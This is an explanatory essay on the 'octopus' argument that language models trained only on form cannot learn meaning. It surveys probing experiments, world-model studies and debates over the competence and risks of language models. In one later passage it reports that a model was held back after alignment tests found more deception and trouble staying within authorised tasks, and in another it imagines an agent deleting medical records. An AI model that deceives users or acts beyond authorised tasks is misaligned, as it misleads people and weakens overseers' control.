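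These results are hard to interpret because the classifier also learns. If a model stored only the list of moves so far, a powerful classifier could learn the rules of the game and work out the position from that list, making it look as if the model had represented the position. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, therefore count any readout that the tester supplies as part of the measuring instrument. Evidence that the system itself interprets its symbols that way has to come from its own mechanisms.

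Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran the experiment closest to Bender and Koller's Java case. They trained a model to predict text containing short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program came a few examples of the grid before and after the program had run. The text never showed where the robot was between commands.

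A probe could still read these intermediate states from the model's activity, and did so more accurately as training went on. By the end, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks. In the second half of training, the probe's accuracy rose almost linearly with the model's success at writing programs. The probe could also read states the robot would reach only after commands the model had not yet written, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign of something like intent.

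To check that the probe wasn't working out the robot's states itself, the researchers changed what the commands meant. For example, the command for turning left might now turn the robot right. They recalculated the robot's state after every step and trained a new probe to read these altered states from the same model. If the original probe had worked out the states from a stored list of commands, the new one should have learned the new meanings just as easily. It did worse, which suggests that the model's activity contained information about what the commands originally meant.

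Bender and Koller would call the before-and-after examples partial grounding, which limits what this result shows about the learning claim. But Jin and Rinard trained their model only to predict the next symbol, and it learned to use the examples without any special mechanism, as Michael expected models would with unit tests.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) used training text with no such examples. They chose Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips the trapped discs to her colour. The researchers trained a GPT model on lists of moves, such as "A4", from 20 million games of random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or any information about the board.

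After training, only about 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. There are far too many possible games to memorise. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and tested the model on those games. The model did almost as well.

Their best probe read the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7%. As a control, they tried the same kind of probe on an untrained model with random weights that received the same moves. The error rate rose to about 26%, so the probe alone could not account for the accuracy on the trained model.

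They then altered the numbers inside the trained model until the probe showed the board with one disc flipped, without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. On average, its predictions differed from the legal moves on the new board by about 0.1 of a move, compared with more than 2.5 without the alteration. Williams asks for this kind of evidence because it shows that the model uses its internal board to make predictions.

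Later work made it harder to attribute the result to the probe rather than the model. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler probe worked on the same trained model if it distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised" grounding, which uses no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

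The Othello results are a problem for the learning claim. An Othello position is no more abstract than a file system, which Bender and Koller accept as something language can be about. The model was trained only on expressions, yet it reconstructed much of what they described, which Bender and Koller assume in their argument is impossible.

Bender and Koller could reply that a list of Othello moves fixes the position completely, while no conversation fixes where the bear is, and that the model couldn't recognise an Othello board in a shop. Both points are fair, but they make the dispute depend on how much a given body of text leaves out, and the learning claim was supposed to hold *a priori*.

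### Matching words to pictures

Nobody can write down the state of the world after every sentence of ordinary English and train a probe to find it. Researchers can instead compare how a text model arranges words with how a vision model arranges pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys experiments of this kind.

Schnaus and colleagues matched vision models to language models without any paired data. Their program looked for the assignment of words to images that made the distances between words best match the distances between images. It correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as frogs and trucks, compared with 10% for guessing. In a smaller trial with ten classes, where they could check every possible assignment, they got up to 100% right.

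It now seems that a learner could make some progress even on Bender and Koller's unlabelled-photograph test, though telling frogs from trucks is much easier than counting jumping dogs.

Aho and colleagues tested something closer to Michael's case of the octopus going ashore. Their artificial learner started with a few known links between words and images, then had to pair two new words with two new images. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. A little grounding does seem to help a lot, as Bender granted it might, but choosing between two pairings is much easier than finding a coconut on an island full of unfamiliar things.

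Ramidi and Scharp warn against concluding that these models have discovered the fundamental structure of reality. The match might come from the methods that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth that affect all our data. If it came only from the methods, it would not be evidence of what text contains, but they think a robust match remains after researchers control for this. Conditions on Earth are less of a problem for O's defenders, since A and B live there too.

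### Invented languages

Bender and Koller argued that O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Invented words are a good way to test this, since a model can't have memorised how people use them. OpenAI told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. The model wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" before going outside to eat ice cream. It used the verb more or less correctly, though the sequence of events is hard to explain.

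Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues reported a much harder test in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026). They described fictional languages in plain English and asked models to use them. The rules combined features rare or unknown in real languages, so relying on familiar word patterns often led to the wrong answer. The prompts contained no examples of correct output. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule.

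The researchers used three kinds of task. The first checked whether a model treated an instruction to use a feature differently from a mention of it. The second checked whether a model followed an instruction to ignore the usual similarities between words. In the third, models produced translations, which the researchers compared with an answer key. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the key exactly, although the tasks were hard and the models varied a lot.

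Zimmerman and colleagues aimed these tests at the strong "stochastic parrot" view that models only recombine superficial patterns, and the results are good evidence against it. The results also weaken the argument that O would need to memorise his replies, but they are much weaker evidence against the learning claim, because both the English instructions and the invented sentences are form. Llama was the only model they chose as a base model (one not later trained to follow instructions), and its results moved less in the predicted direction. Zimmerman and colleagues say they have shown that some abstraction exists, but do not claim that it amounts to human understanding.

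### Bad maps and missing senses

A model can also make accurate predictions from an inaccurate representation of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always chose legal turns, and a probe of their internal states usually identified the junction the taxi had reached. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist, including some that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others.

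The researchers proposed a stricter test. A model should recognize that two routes to the same junction leave the same onward journeys open, and it should distinguish routes that lead to different junctions. The taxi models often failed this test. They also coped badly with detours that a driver who knew the streets could have handled. When the researchers forced an unexpected turn about once in every hundred moves, models trained on efficient routes completed about two-thirds of their journeys, down from nearly all.

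This supports a modest version of the performance claim, since a model can seem faultless until something unusual happens, such as a bear attack. It doesn't show that directions can't teach a model the map. Models trained on random wandering handled detours much better, and an Othello model trained on random games did better on the stricter test than one trained on championship games. This puts O at a disadvantage, because A and B don't talk at random and, like good Othello players, cover only a small part of what is possible.

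People also tend not to write what is obvious, and they dwell on what is odd. Michael points out that "pigs fly" may well be more common in print than "pigs walk". He applies this to Allyson Ettinger's tests of BERT, in which the model's top suggestions for completing "A robin is not a..." were "robin" and "bird". As with GPT-2 and the bear, he argues that the model may still have had the relevant knowledge. This is possible, but the completions are not evidence that it did.

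If people rarely write about how things look or feel, text-trained models should know less about these qualities. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings included how pleasant something is, how much people experience it through smell, and how much they use their hands or feet to interact with it. Models agreed with people most on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones.

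This suggests that O could learn more about "justice" than about "coconut", which fits the view that meaning has many parts and text teaches some of them better than others. However, the chat models in the comparison had also learned from human feedback, so it is not a clean test of text-only models. Text may still contain some sensory knowledge. Branwen's page *GPT 3* mentions that Harley Turan got GPT-3 to give plausible colour codes for emoji, though web pages often put colour codes next to the names of colours.

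Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual features. This supports Bender and Koller's view that pictures can supply some of what text lacks.

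## What the argument says about the competence and risks of language models

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, turned the octopus argument into a warning about risk. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. A stochastic parrot joins pieces of language according to how often they occurred together in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of Bender's co-authors, led Google's AI ethics team. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and the dispute ended with her departure.

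### From octopus to parrot

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is largely about other problems, such as the energy that large models use and datasets too big for anyone to document. It takes the definition of a language model from the octopus paper, along with the conclusion that such a system doesn't understand language, and adds an account of who gets hurt. Bender and colleagues write that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it and isn't based on "any model of the world" or of what the reader is thinking. Readers assume otherwise because they are used to text written by someone who meant something by it.

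Suppose A asks whether the berries by the stream are safe, and O replies, "Yes, I eat them all the time," because B used to say that about fruit. From B this would be testimony, because he would have eaten the berries and A could blame him if they made her ill. O has never seen a berry, but A gives O's answer the same weight. Bender made this point in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, where she said a model's words "didn't actually come from anybody", according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*.

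This warning doesn't depend on the performance claim, since it applies even if nobody ever finds O out. If anything, it gets more serious as models improve, since clumsy text misleads fewer people. O's reply lacks both an author who knows about berries and someone to hold responsible. A law could provide someone to hold responsible by making companies liable for what their chatbots tell customers, but it wouldn't improve the model's understanding.

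The phrase "any model of the world" is stronger than the warning requires. Taken literally, it is a claim about what is inside the model, and the Othello experiments are evidence against it as a general rule. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage, defends the weaker claim that the model reflects how people talk, not the current state of the world. He finds the part about the reader's state of mind harder to defend, because companies now use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

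Bender and colleagues also support their claim by saying that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio notes that this is easy to rebut, since much of the web consists of people doing just that. He answers that the data preserves the words but leaves out the intent. This repeats the octopus argument's second premise, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that O could infer intents from words.

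Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026, Mitchell in a post titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. The original paper applied the phrase to systems trained on string prediction, not to AI in general, which also includes chess programs and software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the term "AI" altogether, arguing that it makes a collection of separate, purpose-built systems look like one thing that can learn anything. In popular use, though, "stochastic parrot" has spread well beyond its definition. Zimmerman and colleagues observe that people often apply it to models quite unlike those of 2021, and that many take it to mean that no model trained on text could ever form abstractions.

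### Whether the premise still fits

The octopus learns only from the messages it hears. Developers still begin by training a model to predict text, but they then add other kinds of training. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes most of these. Bender and Koller had already exempted some of them from their argument in 2020.

- **Images.** Many models learn from pictures paired with text. Bender and Koller exempted such data explicitly.
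- **Worked solutions.** People write out step-by-step answers to problems, and the model learns to imitate them. These are still only text, so on a strict reading they change nothing. But if the tag "tl;dr" might supply more than form, as Bender and Koller allowed, a question paired with a good answer seems to supply at least as much.
- **Human ratings.** People rank several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict the rankings, then adjust the first to score well with it. This resembles the exempted records of dialogues that show whether the listener understood.
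- **Checked results.** In mathematics and programming, software can test whether an answer is right, and the model gets a reward if it is. This is close to what Bender and Koller withheld in their Java example.

If A marked each of O's replies over the cable "helpful" or "useless", O could guess what she wanted, act on the guess and find out whether he was right. The argument that he can learn nothing of her intents depends on his having no way to form and test such guesses, so it would no longer apply to him. He still couldn't pick out a coconut, and he might learn more about what pleases A than about what is true.

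So the premise doesn't fit most of the systems people use today, and Bender and Koller's argument doesn't settle whether those systems understand anything. Someone who thinks a current model lacks meaning needs a different argument, perhaps that ratings and test results are too weak a connection to the world. Even by Bender and Koller's definition of understanding, a model that learned from captioned photographs may partly understand sentences about what is in a picture.

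Access to outside information is a harder case, because it arrives after training. Salvaggio imagines a model that looks up a live timetable to see whether a train has left. He thinks this makes the model more useful but changes little about meaning, since the timetable is just more text. That reason is not enough, because a woman who checks the timetable from her kitchen also gets only text, and she knows that the train has gone. Salvaggio could reply that she has seen trains, but then her earlier experience makes the difference, and the question is again what the model learned before it looked at the timetable.

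### From "it lacks meaning" to "it is incompetent"

In a lecture at Harvey Mudd, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy. Her slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), give the lecture's date as 12 November 2024.

If "by chance" means no better than random guessing, the remark is false, and it was false then. A random guess at the sum of two three-digit numbers is right roughly one time in a thousand, while GPT-3 got 80% of such sums right.

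On a more charitable reading, the remark means that nothing safeguards the truth of a model's output, which is a fair description of a text-only model. Such a model learns to produce likely text, and its output is often true because likely text is often true. It resembles a clerk who copies tide tables in a script she can't read. Her copies are nearly always right, but she wouldn't notice if someone handed her a table for the wrong port. On this reading, the remark isn't about how often the model is right, though the Magic 8 Ball comparison suggests that it is. The description also fits current systems less well. If a developer rewards a model for answers that pass a check, training selects for correct answers.

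Bender's response to systems that look up documents before they reply was that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". However, looking things up does help with one of her complaints, that readers can't tell where a model's words came from. If the system gives its sources, readers can check them.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, an improvement that would not happen if the agents' successes were luck.

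The argument suggests that language models should find physical tasks harder still, since O couldn't have built the coconut catapult even with the materials in front of him. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. The result fits poorly with Bender's description of AI as a set of separate systems, each built for its own purpose, because chatbots weren't built to control robots. However, the best model still failed 39 times, and a simulation is more forgiving than the physical world.

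None of this refutes the learning claim, because these models did not learn from text alone. But it does defeat the inference that models without meaning must be incompetent. Either the models have learned some meaning, and the inference starts from a false premise, or they haven't, and systems without meaning can do a good deal of skilled work. A particular model's work may still fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the taxi models' routes did when researchers forced unexpected turns, but only a test of that model can show this.

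Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". The tasks this excludes are hard to identify, because mathematical proofs, computer programs, contracts and the commands that move a robot's arm are all strings of symbols. If every task with written output can be approached this way, the claim is true but can't be used to predict what models will fail to do. Otherwise, we need to know which tasks can, and the obvious way to find out is to see where models succeed.

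Kempt and Lavie think the parrot was an apt image for early models but is no longer useful, partly because recent models write out intermediate steps, check them and use them to continue. These models gain information from their own output, which parrots do not. Kempt and Lavie also think the metaphor confuses being different with being worse, since a model's speech is fundamentally different from ours but not worse for that reason. They still expect models to fail in odd ways because they lack grounding and common sense.

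Some criticism of language models doesn't depend on their being incompetent. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, keep the parrot metaphor but argue that whether language models work is the wrong question. They ask in what sense the models work and who is harmed, for example what people lose when they hand their thinking over to a machine, or whose jobs disappear. Better benchmark scores don't answer that objection, and some of these harms may grow if models do the work well enough to replace people.

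### From "it lacks meaning" to "it is not dangerous"

Bender and her co-authors thought that models were dangerous partly because the models lacked meaning and readers didn't notice, and they never drew this inference. But someone who has only heard the slogan could easily draw it, and Kempt and Lavie worry about such readers. A person who pictures a parrot may take fewer precautions and see less need for regulation.

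The harm a system causes comes from what it does, whether or not it means anything by its words. In the octopus story, O's words can affect the island only through A, who has to read, interpret and act on them. Most language models affected the world the same way in 2020. Today, people connect models to software that carries out their output directly. If an agent writes a command to delete a folder of medical records, the computer deletes the folder. Nobody has to mistake the command for the work of a thinking author, and the harm to the patients is the same whether or not the model knew what a medical record was.

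Developers already test models by their behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

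Bender would probably want to replace the word "deception". In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing systems by what people build them or use them to do, and assigning agency to the people. Following the first half of this advice, one could say that the model more often produced text that would give its users a false picture. This wording is useful because it doesn't suggest malice, and it leaves the reason for holding the model back just as strong.

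The second half of the advice is harder to follow when a model does something nobody authorised. The company remains responsible for building and releasing the model, and Bender and Inie are right that talk of rebellious machines can hide this. But to prevent another incident, engineers need to know what the model tends to do without being asked, and a description that mentions only people's purposes leaves that out.

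A more serious argument for reassurance does not cover current models, because they fall outside the premise of the performance claim it relies on. The argument is that causing great harm on purpose would require planning in a changing world, where the claim predicts that a system without grounding will eventually go wrong. Such a system might fail to carry out a plot, just as O would fail to help with the bear. But "eventually" could be a long time, and a system that goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions is also dangerous if someone has put it in charge of a power station.

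### Saying too little and saying too much

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers in language processing had begun to understate what their systems could do, and that this was itself dangerous. He called the octopus paper's central claim "sound and important" on some definitions of meaning, but objected to how others had used it. One paper cited it to say that models were merely exploiting biased patterns in tests. Another cited it to motivate a new training technique, as if Bender and Koller had found a fault that better engineering could fix, although the technique still used only form.

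Bowman points out that a translation system could consult a rich internal model of the world for every sentence and still count as working without meaning, if it had built that model from text alone. He concludes that the argument can't be used to predict anything about tasks that take place entirely in language. He is right about the learning claim, but Bender and Koller also made the performance claim, so readers who took the paper to be about performance were not simply misreading it.

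Bowman found other ways that researchers understate what language models can do. In 2017 Jia and Liang automatically altered a reading test in a way that fooled the best systems but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, yet researchers kept citing the original result as a fact about "current" systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference and found that none examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

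Bowman thinks this is dangerous partly because it can make critics less credible. Imagine a company that screens job applications with a language model. A researcher tells the manager that the model doesn't understand language and that it discriminates against women. The manager can see that the model sorts applications quickly and mostly as she would, so she dismisses the first criticism. She then has little reason to believe the discrimination claim, which may be true and matters more. Bowman also argues that if models come close to human performance on the main problems of language, the effects on work, education and surveillance will be enormous, and people who have been told that this can't happen won't plan for it.

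Overstating what language models can do also carries concrete risks. A manager who believes that the model "understands" applications may stop reading them herself. Bender's slides contrast language models with older chatbots, which handled a fixed range of requests, so users could see fairly clearly what they were for. A system that replies fluently to anything doesn't show users where its competence stops. Bender and Koller complained that loose talk of understanding in research papers feeds hype in the press, and Bowman agrees that hype encourages reckless use. He wants researchers to correct both overstatement and understatement.

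The two warnings are about different things, what a model can do at its best and how far anyone can rely on it. On the Remote Labor Index, the best reported score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% a year later, so anyone still quoting the older figure would have understated it by a factor of about sixteen. But nearly six projects in ten still fell short of the professional's work, and a client who can't judge the work herself won't know which ones.

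Bowman's case gives readers of an evaluation a reason to check which model the researchers tested, when it came out and how they chose the questions. Some test sets consist only of questions that a particular model got wrong. That model will score zero on them however good it is, so its score is almost no evidence of its overall ability. Closely related models will do badly too. A careful person could also score zero on a set built from the questions where her judgement differed from the majority's.

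The case against overstating what language models can do is a reason to examine their successes closely. Zimmerman and colleagues, who reject the strong parrot view, still warn that plausible output doesn't reveal how a model produced it, so a model can do well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is named after. A reader should ask whether the test resembles the intended use and what the failures looked like. Errors that read like correct answers are more dangerous than obvious ones because they may be entered into a patient's file, for example, before anyone notices them.

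Whether to worry more about overestimating or underestimating a model depends on the decision. A good score on a general reading test should not much reassure a hospital that is choosing software to summarise patients' notes. A developer checking whether a model could help someone break into a computer network should not rely much on a poor score either, because a better prompt or more attempts might have succeeded.
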